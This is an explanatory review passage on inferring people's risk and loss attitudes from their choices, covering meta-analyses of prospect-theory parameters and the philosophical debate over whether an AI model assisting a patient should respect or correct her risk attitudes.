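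### Risk and patience together

How a client should invest may also depend on when she wants to spend the money, but her portfolio alone may reveal nothing about this. In the standard model with power utility, where the mean-variance rule also holds, her patience affects her spending but not the best share of her wealth to hold in risky assets. A learner that observes both her spending and her portfolio therefore has more information about her preferences.

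*Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) proves that a client's spending and investment decisions together can identify both her utility functions and how she discounts the future. Her discount rate may change over time, for example to reflect paying for a child's education. But the learner must know how much she would spend and invest at every date and level of wealth, as well as the average return and volatility of shares. The proof assumes that she knows this return and volatility too.

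To make their algorithm practical, Cao and colleagues assume that the client is noisily rational and has a constant discount factor. They prove that the true parameters are a stationary point of the likelihood, which is concave around them. In one simulation, the algorithm recovered a discount factor of 0.3 and a utility parameter of 2 within 100 steps. However, the learner had the client's complete policy, while a real adviser would see only one history of decisions.

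### What else a portfolio reflects

Beliefs are not the only thing that can mislead the learner. Each investor below has half her account in shares, so a learner that assumes a 5% excess return and 18% volatility infers a risk aversion of 3.1 for all of them:

| What the learner overlooks | True risk aversion |
|---|---|
| She thinks the volatility of shares is 25% | 1.6 |
| She pays a fee of 1% a year on her shares | 2.5 |
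| Shares have risen 40% since she chose, and she has not rebalanced | 3.7 |
| She has the same amount again in savings at another bank | 6.2 |

Some people never choose a portfolio. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea showed in 2001 that when a US company began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan, many kept the default fund, which held no shares. A learner that treated the default as their choice would infer unlimited risk aversion.

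An adviser has often chosen the client's portfolio. In *Measuring Financial Advice*, Thompson, Feng and colleagues (2021) compared risk profiles from questionnaires with the portfolios of 27,644 clients of a Canadian investment firm, who could trade only through an adviser. They converted both into value-at-risk, here the loss that an account has a 1% chance of exceeding. On the last day of the data, 86.7% of the accounts were at or below the risk in the client's profile. The median profile allowed a loss of 12.2%, while the median portfolio had a value-at-risk of 10.9%.

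Thompson and colleagues find that the advisers were systematically conservative, and note that an adviser can defend too little risk to regulators more easily than too much. A learner would attribute this caution to the clients and conclude that they were more cautious than their profiles indicated. Portfolios also rarely changed after a client's profile did. One client had the same profile for all five of her accounts, yet their value-at-risk ranged from 8.8% to 10.9%, so a learner's estimate of her risk tolerance would depend on which account it saw.

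The questionnaire is not a reliable standard for judging the portfolio either. *Mind the Gap* (Ross, 2017) summarises a study of clients at a large Italian bank, whose self-assessed risk tolerance did not always match their portfolios. Some demographic groups were more inconsistent than others. *Reconciling Self-Assessed with Psychometric Risk Tolerance* describes a further gap between self-assessments and psychometric tests. When two measures disagree, the comparison alone does not show which is wrong.

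One response is to estimate some of the other influences as well. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) infers risk aversion together with sensitivity to trading costs and dislike of companies with poor environmental or social records. If an investor avoids trading because it is expensive, the method could then account for this without inferring a change in her risk aversion. The investors were simulated, so the study does not show whether the method can separate these motives in real accounts.

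### Can these methods recover a prospect-theory investor?

None of the methods above estimates the full set of prospect-theory parameters. The mean-variance model has no loss aversion, and Cao and colleagues require concave utility, which rules out risk-seeking over losses. Cheng and colleagues' risk measures have no reference point. According to Alsabah and colleagues, Schwab's robo-adviser weighted losses twice as heavily as equal gains in part of its calculations, but this weight was fixed, not estimated for each client.

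Adding loss aversion to the model would not be enough, because a portfolio may reveal very little about it. Suppose an investor counts any return below that of the safe asset as a loss, weights losses by λ, and otherwise values money linearly. If annual excess returns are normally distributed with a mean of 5% and a volatility of 18%, her average gain from shares is about twice her average loss. She therefore holds no shares if λ is above 2.0 and as many as she can if it is below. The learner can infer only whether her λ is above or below 2.0. Tversky and Kahneman's exponents and probability weights would move this threshold, but she would still hold either no shares or as many as she can, because doubling her investment multiplies the value of every gain and loss by the same factor.

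A different reference point changes the result. If the safe asset pays 2% and she counts an outcome as a loss only if it leaves her with less than she started with, a λ of 2.25 leads her to hold about 19% in shares. An analyst using the mean-variance rule would infer from this a risk aversion of about 8. The result also depends on how often she judges her returns. With the same λ and the safe return as her reference point, she holds no shares if she judges her returns every year, but puts everything in shares if she judges them every five years.

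To infer an investor's loss aversion, λ, from her portfolio, an adviser would need to know what returns she expects, what she counts as a loss and how often she checks her account. Questions about gambles with stated odds and both gains and losses could help, but she may not treat a loss in a questionnaire as she treats a fall in her savings.

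## Which biases and parameter values are reliable enough to encode?

When someone's own choices reveal too little about her loss aversion or probability weighting, a designer can take values from published experiments instead. Four questions help to decide whether a bias is reliable enough for this:

- Does the effect appear again when other researchers repeat the experiment?
- Does it run in the same direction for most people?
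- Is it about the same size in different tasks?
- Does a model that includes it predict new choices better?

A bias can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. If an effect replicates and nearly always has the same direction, but its size varies, a designer can assume the direction but still has to estimate the size.

### Repeating the choices behind prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky based the 1979 version of prospect theory on hypothetical choices, with 64 to 141 people answering each question. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the original 20 questions, after converting the amounts into current local currency.

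Prospect theory rests mainly on contrasts between pairs of questions. For example, many people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. That preference weakens or reverses when both probabilities are divided by four, so that the choice is between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Expected utility theory predicts the same choice both times. With all countries pooled, 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated, and ten of them replicated in every country. However, 77% of the effects measured on individual questions in individual countries were smaller than the 1979 originals.

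The least reliable result was the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk with likely gains but seek it with likely losses. It replicated in 73% of cases overall, but one of its contrasts held in only 16% of countries. Ruggeri and colleagues think that contrast failed because people were evenly split on both of its questions, so there was no overall preference to reverse. A 2025 replication, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, found that people avoided risk more with gains than with losses, with a fairly large effect (Cramér's V of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1).

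A designer can't assume that a particular person shows every effect. Prospect theory could account for 91% of people's pairs of answers, and 47% fitted prospect theory but not expected utility. These figures are clearly better than chance, but they are weaker evidence about individuals than they look. Only one of the four possible pairs of answers to a contrast counts against prospect theory, so someone who flipped a coin for every question would score 75% on the first measure and 25% on the second. The designer also can't guess who will show every effect, since no demographic variable consistently predicted people's choices.

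### Anchoring and overconfidence

Anchoring replicates very well in its classic form. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated 13 psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Four of its questions tested anchoring. One told some people that Mount Everest was more than 2,000 feet high and others that it was less than 45,500 feet, then asked them to estimate its height. All four effects replicated, with sizes ranging from a little over one standard deviation to more than two, compared with 0.93 in the original study.

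Those numbers are a poor guide to how far an anchor will shift a rating. The anchors were extreme, most people didn't know the answers, and both statements about Everest were true, so part of the shift may have been a sensible response to a hint. In the rating tasks described earlier, the weight on the anchor ranged from 0.03 to about 0.35, and in yes-or-no tasks it was negative. It is therefore safe to assume anchoring when people estimate a number they are unsure of, but its strength has to be measured for each task.

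The three kinds of overconfidence differ in reliability. Overprecision, being too sure of one's beliefs, is the most consistent. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from US financial executives over ten years. The executives' 80% confidence intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. If returns were normally distributed around the forecasts, the intervals would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80%. The effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts, because everyone who forecast the same period faced the same outcome, and a few surprising years could make all of them look overprecise.

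Overestimation and overplacement can both reverse depending on how hard the task is. Don Moore and Paul Healy (2008) gave 82 people a series of short quizzes of varying difficulty. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy ones, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others. In Ola Svenson's (1981) survey of 161 students, 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes placed themselves in the more skilful half of drivers. This fits the quiz results, since driving feels easy to most drivers. Someone learning to steer an unfamiliar robot arm might well rank themselves too low instead, and a designer who had built in overplacement from the driving survey would then correct in the wrong direction.

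### How large is loss aversion?

Many researchers still set the loss-aversion coefficient λ to 2.25, the 1992 median. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 papers in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. They put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. In their 2021 working paper, 93.9% of the estimates were above 1. Most of the estimates describe a whole group of participants, so this doesn't mean that 94% of people are loss averse.

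Two earlier reviews, which the working paper discusses, found lower values. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) analysed 109 estimates from studies of how consumers choose brands, and obtained 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the model. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) fitted the same version of cumulative prospect theory to the raw data from 17 published articles on gambles with both gains and losses, and got an average of 1.31.

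Someone with a λ of 1.31 will risk losing $10 on a coin flip for a chance to win a little over $13, while someone with a λ of 1.955 needs a chance to win nearly $20. This assumes that both otherwise value money linearly and weight the two outcomes equally.

The estimates disagree partly because each team counted different things. Brown and colleagues used reported values, which rest on different definitions of λ and different utility functions. Refitting everything with one model removes those differences but limits the sample to 19 estimates from studies whose data were available. Selective publication may also raise the average, since Neumann and Böckenholt found lower values in unpublished studies. A designer who needs a single value should probably choose one below 2, and should check whether using 1.3 would change the result.

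David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that losses do not, as a general rule, have more impact than gains. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, reviews the main alternative explanation, inertia. People often demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Researchers usually attribute this to loss aversion, but someone who prefers to leave things as they are would behave the same way. Collins finds better evidence for loss aversion in choices about risky bets, though even there the effect depends on how the experimenter sets up the choice and on the stakes being large enough to matter.

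Defenders of loss aversion accept that it varies but maintain that it is real. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues (2020) tested for it in five samples totaling 17,720 people. People with more knowledge or experience of a subject were less loss averse, but people at every level of knowledge were loss averse to some degree.

A robot could help distinguish inertia from strong loss aversion (a high λ) by changing what happens if its partner does nothing. Suppose she declines a risky shortcut whenever the robot proposes one. If she also cancels the shortcut when the robot has already selected it, inertia can't be the reason she avoids it. If she lets it go ahead, a high λ is a poor explanation for her earlier refusals.

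### The range of gains and losses

Even within one type of gamble, λ depends on the amounts an experimenter includes. Walasek and Stewart (2015) asked people to accept or reject 50–50 gambles and varied the ranges of gains and losses. Loss aversion appeared when gains covered a wider range than losses, as they do in many experiments. It disappeared when the ranges were equal and reversed when losses covered the wider range.

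One possible reason is that people judge an amount by how it ranks among the amounts they have recently seen. If gains are spread evenly up to $40 and losses evenly up to $20, a $20 gain ranks halfway up the gains and a $20 loss ranks as the largest loss. Someone who judged amounts entirely by rank would treat the loss as twice as large as the gain, and a learner would infer a λ of 2. If the ranges were swapped, the learner would infer a λ of 0.5 for the same person.

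Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2020 that the groups had faced different gambles, so their λs were not comparable. When they used only the gambles that every group had seen, the difference in λ disappeared. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart agreed in their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, but pointed out that the groups had still accepted these common gambles at very different rates. They also found that estimates of λ from such choices did not agree even between random halves of the same data.

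Both sides' findings are evidence against applying a λ fitted on one set of options to another. If an investment app shows possible gains of up to 40% and losses of up to 20%, its users' choices may be loss averse partly because of those ranges. A λ estimated from those choices could be wrong when the app shows different ranges.

### How much do people distort stated odds?

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of prospect theory's other parameters. It combines 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people in 69 countries. Participants in all the studies were told the probabilities. The average exponent for gains was about 0.67, which makes utility considerably more curved than Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992.

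The main parameter for probability weighting, γ, measures how strongly people respond to changes in probability, and a value of 1 means no distortion. It averaged 0.68. In one common formula,

w(p) / (1 − w(p)) = (p / (1 − p))^γ

so with γ = 0.68, a 1% chance counts as about 4% and a 95% chance as about 88%.

The direction of this effect is much easier to predict than its size. Imai and colleagues calculate a 99.2% probability that a new study of the same kind would find a γ below 1. But the middle half of the reported values ranges from 0.55 to 0.83, and across that range people would treat a 1% chance as if it were between 2% and 7%. Differences in the studies' formulas, participants, rewards and locations explained only about a fifth of the variation.

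The best predictor of these estimates was how researchers asked the question. When people compared a gamble with a list of sure amounts, the exponent for gains was about 0.25 higher than when they chose between two options, and γ was lower. Tversky and Kahneman used such lists in 1992, which may help explain why their exponent of 0.88 is so close to 1. This is a reason not to use 0.88 in a learner that observes plain choices between two options.

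### Odds that people learn for themselves

People almost always learn the probability of a traffic jam or a dropped cup from experience rather than by reading it, and this can reverse the usual pattern. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) illustrates this with a 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, in which one group read the odds while the other could draw as many sample outcomes from each option as they liked before making one choice that counted.

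| Gamble | Alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

People who read the odds acted as if the rarer outcome was more likely than it was, while people who sampled outcomes acted as if it was less likely.

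Wulff and colleagues then analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The two groups differed by 9.7 percentage points on average, by about 20 points when one option was safe, and by almost nothing when both were risky.

Most of the gap arises because people draw too few samples. When one option was safe, people typically drew 14 samples in total. If seven of those come from a gamble with a 10% chance of a large loss, a person has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Across all experiments that let people decide when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases.

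It is less clear how people weight the rare events they do see. Of the 32 published analyses that Wulff and colleagues list, 12 found that people underweighted such events and 14 that they overweighted them. The rest found something in between or reached no conclusion. Both findings can be true of the same person, depending on whether her choices are compared with the true probability or with the frequency she has experienced. If traffic jams happen on 10% of days but she has met one on only 5% of hers, she may treat the chance as 8%, which is below the true rate but above the rate she has experienced. *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description–Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022) reports results of this kind. Unrepresentative samples were the only single cause of the gap with a significant effect, and people generally overweighted the rare events they had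 sampled.

Real choices often mix described and experienced options, as when a navigation app states the risk of delay on a new road and the driver compares that road with her usual one. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, studied this case in two experiments. The fitted value and weighting functions clearly differed between choices with two described options and choices with two experienced ones. When one option was described and the other experienced, the same functions fitted both. So the right weighting curve for the usual road can depend on how the driver learned about the alternative.

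It is useful for a learner to model what a person has seen separately from how she weights it. Suppose an app logs the trips of two commuters who can take the same motorway, which is jammed one day in five. One has driven it for years. The other has driven it for a week and has about a one-in-three chance of not having met a jam yet. If the newer driver takes the motorway, her choice may be very weak evidence about her attitude to risk. The app's log of her trips would explain that choice better than any published value of γ.

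### Preferences or mistakes?

The pattern in described gambles might not come from risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, showed people 100 boxes, of which, for example, 90 contained $25 and 10 contained nothing. The lottery version paid the contents of one box chosen at random. The other version, which he calls a deterministic mirror, paid the average of all 100 boxes, so the boxes in this example were worth exactly $22.50 and valuing them at any other amount was a mistake.

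In several experiments with 673 people in total, mirrors produced much the same pattern as lotteries. People overvalued 10 boxes of $25 and undervalued 90 of them. They also appeared loss averse in mirrors where, at the amounts that mattered, no loss was possible. Those who deviated most on mirrors also deviated most on lotteries. Oprea concludes that probability weighting and loss aversion are largely mistakes people make when something is hard to value.

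Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) reanalysed the data in a comment on the paper and blamed a confusing design. Three quarters of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median valuation of a mirror equalled its true value, while the median valuation of a lottery followed prospect theory. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

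Confusion can imitate probability weighting. Suppose three quarters of people value every mirror correctly and the rest pick a random amount between $0 and $25:

| | True value | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror of a 10% chance of $25 | $2.50 | $5.00 | about $2.50 |
| Mirror of a 90% chance of $25 | $22.50 | $20.00 | about $22.50 |

The means show the typical distortion even though no individual has it, which is why the two sides went on to argue about averages. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, Oprea (2025) showed that even among people who made no errors, mean valuations of mirrors deviated as prospect theory predicts. About 75% of the deviations went in that direction, and deviations on mirrors still correlated with those on lotteries. He also objected that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that people's error rate dropped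 as they went along. Simonsohn (2025) defended the median in a follow-up post, *"Complexity" 2*.

None of the three results in Oprea's reply rules out careless answers. When the true value is near one end of the scale, most random answers fall on the side that prospect theory predicts. Someone who is careless with mirrors is probably careless with lotteries too. A choice between two options is a better test, because random answers then push the result towards an even split. According to Data Colada, Wu ran such an experiment and found that with lotteries, but not with mirrors, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones. But only about half took the 10% gamble, so the support for prospect theory was incomplete.

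The dispute matters less for prediction than for inference. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea stresses that prospect theory has always been a descriptive theory and that he isn't rejecting it as one. If the robot's operator keeps answering the same kind of question, a weighting curve can predict her answers whether they reflect her preferences or confusion. But if the curve partly reflects the difficulty of the question, it may change when the question gets easier. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment in which Oprea and Vieider gave people sample outcomes as well as a full description of the odds, and the usual insensitivity to probability disappeared.

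### Does a person's attitude to risk stay the same?

A person can be consistently cautious in life but inconsistent in experiments. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking. These included self-descriptions, reports of how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling, and tasks with gambles or games. The team found a general factor of risk preference, much like the general factor in intelligence tests. According to the team's summary for the University of Basel, this factor accounted for 61% of the variance that the model explained and was highly reliable over six months.

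The general factor came from the self-reports and the reports of risky activities. The tasks agreed poorly with these measures and with each other. Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers, said in an idw press release that the tasks evidently do not assess risk preference across situations. This is a problem for reward inference because the parameters of prospect theory come from tasks of this kind. A client who says she is cautious may be right about her life in general, but her λ from a set of gambles may still not predict how she drives.

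Within a single task, parameters are more stable. Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur (2012) fitted cumulative prospect theory to people's choices between gambles in two sessions a week apart. All the parameters correlated between the sessions, especially in versions of the theory with fewer parameters. The individually fitted model also predicted people's choices better than expected value, several rules of thumb, or the theory with fixed published values.

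This is the clearest evidence that modelling these biases improves prediction on new data, but it covers only new gambles of the same type, one week later. Results in less similar settings are mixed. Cumulative prospect theory predicted new choices better than noisy rationality in Kwon and colleagues' mazes, where a display showed the odds. But in Yang and colleagues' security game, its ranking of the gates was slightly worse than expected utility's, and fitting Kar and colleagues' simulated poaching data required a probability weighting curve of the opposite shape to the usual one.

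### Published values, personal estimates or plain noise

Published values are most useful when a person reads the odds, the outcomes are amounts of money and the learner has little data about her. Even then, a range is better than a single number. Take the delivery robot's operator, who was indifferent about a shortcut with a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of a collision. If she has read those odds, the meta-analyses imply the following costs of a collision, using the formula for w(p) above and a linear value function:

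| | λ = 1.31 | λ = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.55 | 10 | 6 |
| γ = 0.68 | 17 | 12 |
| γ = 0.83 | 35 | 23 |

Every figure is far below the 99 that a risk-neutral learner would infer, so some correction is almost certainly right for a typical person. But the largest figure is more than five times the smallest. If the robot would behave the same way with a cost of 6 as with a cost of 35, the designer doesn't need a more precise estimate. Otherwise, the robot needs more information about this operator, and individuals will vary more than these study averages do.

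If the operator learned the odds by watching the robot, even the direction is uncertain. She may never have seen a collision and so put the chance at 0.2%. If she is otherwise risk-neutral, her indifference then means that she counts a collision as a loss of about 500, and every entry in the table would make the robot much too reckless.

Fitting each person separately makes sense when the person makes many choices, the odds and stakes vary, and the stakes are known. As in the hierarchical models described earlier, a population prior can stabilize the estimates, but it should come from people doing the same task in the same format. A prior built from lists of sure amounts would start the learner with too little utility curvature for choices between two options, and one built from a different range of gains and losses could have the wrong λ. The prior should also be wide enough to include people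 with no loss aversion or distortion.

A plain noise model is better when the options carry little risk, or when their risks are so similar that the data couldn't separate caution from reward. It is also a reasonable fallback when the robot doesn't know what odds the person has in mind, provided it treats its estimates as valid only for situations like those it has seen. For anchoring and order effects, changing the procedure, for example by showing items in random order, is often easier than modelling the bias.

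Most driving and robot work differs from described gambles in almost every respect that these studies found to matter. Drivers learn the odds from their own trips and rarely experience the worst outcome. They act within seconds and repeat the same choice hundreds of times. Their outcomes are delays and near misses, and there is no agreed measure of how bad these are. When someone takes the same road every day, habit is also a strong alternative explanation to loss aversion.

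Better evidence would come from the task itself. In a driving simulator, a team could vary how often the car ahead brakes, tell half the drivers the rate, and record what each driver sees. It could then fit noisy rationality, expected utility and prospect theory to some of the traffic conditions and compare their predictions on the others. Each model should use the braking rate that the driver saw or was told, because a model with the wrong odds could predict worse for reasons unrelated to risk attitudes.

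## Should an assistant respect or correct risk and loss attitudes?

A woman with chronic back pain can have an operation with a 95% chance of curing her and a 5% chance of leaving her in severe pain for life. She refuses, and says she would need a 99% chance of a cure. Suppose her AI assistant knows she follows cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 parameters. Under the theory, her present state has a utility of 0.91 on a scale where severe pain is 0 and full health is 1. The operation has an expected utility of 0.95, so she should have it by that standard.

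Two tendencies stand between her utility and her choice, and the assistant's advice depends on which of them it keeps:

| What the assistant keeps | Lowest chance of a cure it would accept for her | Advice about this operation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability weighting and loss aversion | 99% | Refuse |
| Probability weighting only | 97% | Refuse |
| Loss aversion only | 96% | Refuse |
| Neither | 91% | Accept |

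### The case for correcting her

The figure of 0.91 comes from a correction that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed for medical and other decisions. Expected utility theory would take her 99% at face value and conclude that her present state is worth 0.99. The correction assumes that she treats her present state, with utility u, as the reference point. A cure is then a gain of 1 − u and severe pain is a loss of u. If she is indifferent when the chance of a cure is p, then

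w⁺(p)(1 − u) = λw⁻(1 − p)u, so u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p))

At 99%, this gives 0.912 / (0.912 + 2.25 × 0.0397), or 0.91. If she had said 90%, the correction would have lowered her utility much further, to 0.65.

The best argument for the correction is that uncorrected answers contradict each other. Asking someone what chance of a cure she would need to accept a gamble usually gives a higher utility than asking what certain outcome she would find as good as a gamble. An assistant that took both answers literally would give advice that depended on which question it had asked. In an experiment, the correction removed this discrepancy. Bleichrodt and his co-authors suggest using it when nobody can discuss the biases with the client.

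However, the 1992 parameters may overcorrect. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) measured the value of health states in five ways with 65 economics students. Prospect theory fitted the answers best overall, but it improved on expected utility only when one of the options was certain. The students also overweighted small probabilities less than people in most earlier studies did.

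That result suggests that the assistant could avoid the correction by making both options risky. It could ask the woman to compare a 35% chance of staying as she is with a smaller chance of full health, with severe pain as the alternative in both cases. If she is indifferent when the smaller chance is 32%, her present state is worth 0.32 / 0.35, or 0.91.

### The case for respecting her caution

Knowing her utility doesn't settle what she should do. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Buchak argues that a rational person can give extra weight to worse outcomes even if she perceives the probabilities correctly. For a gamble with two outcomes, her risk-weighted expected utility is

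u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here p is the chance of the better outcome, and r(p) is the weight she gives that chance. With more than two outcomes, r applies to cumulative probabilities, as in cumulative prospect theory. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the operation is worth 0.95², or about 0.90, slightly less than her present state at 0.91. She can therefore refuse it without misjudging the risk or being loss averse.

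Buchak's defence is that a person who chooses once gets one outcome, not the average. She may reasonably care more about securing a tolerable minimum than about raising the average. In mathematical form, r is a probability-weighting function, so the same choices can look like a mistake to one theorist and a considered attitude to another. (Caution does not explain all of the 1992 curve, though, because it also makes people overvalue small chances of a large gain.)

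The main objection is that such a person can trade her way into a certain loss. Suppose r(p) = p² and she values money linearly. She gets $100 if a coin lands heads and $30 if it lands tails, but after tails she can swap the $30 for an even chance of $100 or nothing. Before the toss, planning to keep the $30 is worth 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 47.5 to her, while planning to gamble gives her a 75% chance of $100, worth 56.25. She would pay $1 to switch to the gamble. But after tails, the gamble is worth only 25, so she would pay another $1 to get the $30 back. She ends up with $99 after heads or $28 after tails, when she could have had $100 or $30.

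She can avoid the loss by foreseeing the second trade and declining the first, or by sticking to her plan. The objection therefore matters most for an assistant that evaluates each trade separately on her behalf.

Another objection is that expected utility can already represent her caution. If she would hate having gambled her health and lost, that regret belongs in the description of the outcome. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends redescribing outcomes in this way. Buchak replies that many such attitudes concern how a person pursues her goals rather than what she gets in the end.

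Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, argues that the prospect-theory correction goes wrong even if expected utility is the right theory of rational choice. She imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally and must choose between 47 cookies for certain and an even chance of 100 or none. Taking the 47 seems as reasonable as gambling, and the axioms of expected utility allow both. But an assistant that works out how much he values each outcome and maximises the average value will always gamble for him. The correction treats the whole effect of probability weighting and loss aversion as error, which assumes that everyone is trying to be risk-neutral.

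Thoma would instead use the expected-utility model that fits the person's actual choices most closely. Take someone who values every dollar equally but distorts probabilities, and who sets these prices on a chance of $100. The last column uses the power function that minimises the squared differences from her prices:

| Chance of $100 | Her own price | Price with weighting removed | Price in the closest expected-utility model |
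|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $10 | $1 |
| 50% | $35 | $50 | $28 |
| 90% | $59 | $90 | $82 |

Thoma's approach keeps the person's caution about the even chance, which the correction removes. But it would have an assistant sell her 10% chance for $2, even though she values it at $20. The model closest to her choices overall can still depart further from a particular choice than the correction does.

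### Is a loss that feels worse really worse?

Probability weighting and loss aversion may deserve different treatment. If the patient treats a 5% risk as 11%, she seems to be making a mistake about the operation. But severe pain might be harder to bear for someone who remembers being better, in which case her loss aversion reflects a real harm. An assistant that corrected her probability weighting but kept her loss aversion would require a 96% chance of a cure and would leave her refusal in place.

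Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker allow for this in a passage that Thoma quotes. They count the extra seriousness of a loss as part of genuine utility if it doesn't depend on how the choice is described. They want to remove only the loss aversion that varies with irrelevant changes in the description.

In practice, it is hard to separate the attitudes an assistant should respect from those it should correct. Thoma describes two people who make identical choices between gambles. One cares only about how much money she ends up with, while the other also cares about the chance of making no loss at all. The same prospect-theory model fits both, but correcting the second person's choices would disregard something she values for its own sake. A patient facing a risk of severe pain could also be wrong about how it would feel, for example if she underestimates how far she would adapt to it. She could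 learn more about that from people who already live with severe pain than from her own choices.

### Is there a rational self underneath?

All of this assumes that the patient has a utility for her present state that her biases obscure. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject this assumption. They argue that trying to recover such preferences, which they call "preference purification", implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology gives little reason to believe that anything in her corresponds to the 0.91.

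Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent because it can rely on structural rationality, the requirement that a person's preferences fit together. That requirement can apply to her even if she doesn't already meet it.

However, there may be several equally good ways to make a person's preferences consistent. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to follow expected utility, and that those who don't are open to sure losses. Someone who gives the usual pair of answers to Allais's problem can become consistent by changing either answer. One change makes her more cautious and the other less so, and her present attitudes may not determine which is right for her. Until she decides, there may be no exact fact about what would serve her best.

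For the patient, this could mean that the utility of her present state lies between 0.91 and 0.99. The assistant could then confidently advise against an operation with a 90% chance of success and in favour of one with a 99.5% chance, but it would have no basis for overruling her at 95%. Thoma warns that when experts insist on an exact answer, they tend to rely on their own values to reach it. Her examples are policies that assume people really want the healthier snack, and corrections that assume they really want to be risk-neutral.

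### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

Even if the patient does have definite values, watching her won't reveal them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The patient's refusal fits all of these accounts:

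| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Being free of pain | She overweights small risks and losses |
| Refusing the operation | She always does what she values most |
| Nothing | She refuses whatever her values are |
| Being in severe pain | She acts exactly as a biased person with the opposite values would |

More data cannot help, because the proof already assumes the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. A learner that assumes prospect theory can separate utility curvature from probability weighting by observing choices at varied odds, but those choices can't show that the weighting is a mistake.

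When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program that reproduces a person's behaviour needs only a short addition to describe her as valuing whatever she does, or as valuing nothing, so these absurd accounts are close to the simplest possible. The account with the opposite values is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

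Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, because a full description of human bias would need so much detail, such as how strongly anchoring affects each person's judgement of each product. The result still leaves open the possibility of inferring values. People often agree about when somebody is making a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. A learner needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. The correction to 0.91 already includes the assumption that weighting and loss aversion are errors.

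### What else could the assistant go by?

The assistant could instead ask the patient how she wants to handle risk. Thoma points out that asking people this removes most of the need to correct them. A personal assistant can have these conversations, unlike a government setting policy for millions. The assistant could show her that she is treating a 5% risk as if it were 11% and ask whether she wants to reconsider.

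Her answer would be better evidence than her first refusal, though still not conclusive. When Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments about the Allais choices in 1974, some changed their minds about which answer was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a person's view of her own rationality depends partly on what she has recently heard and how the question was worded. An assistant that presented only the case for the operation could therefore produce the endorsement it was looking for.

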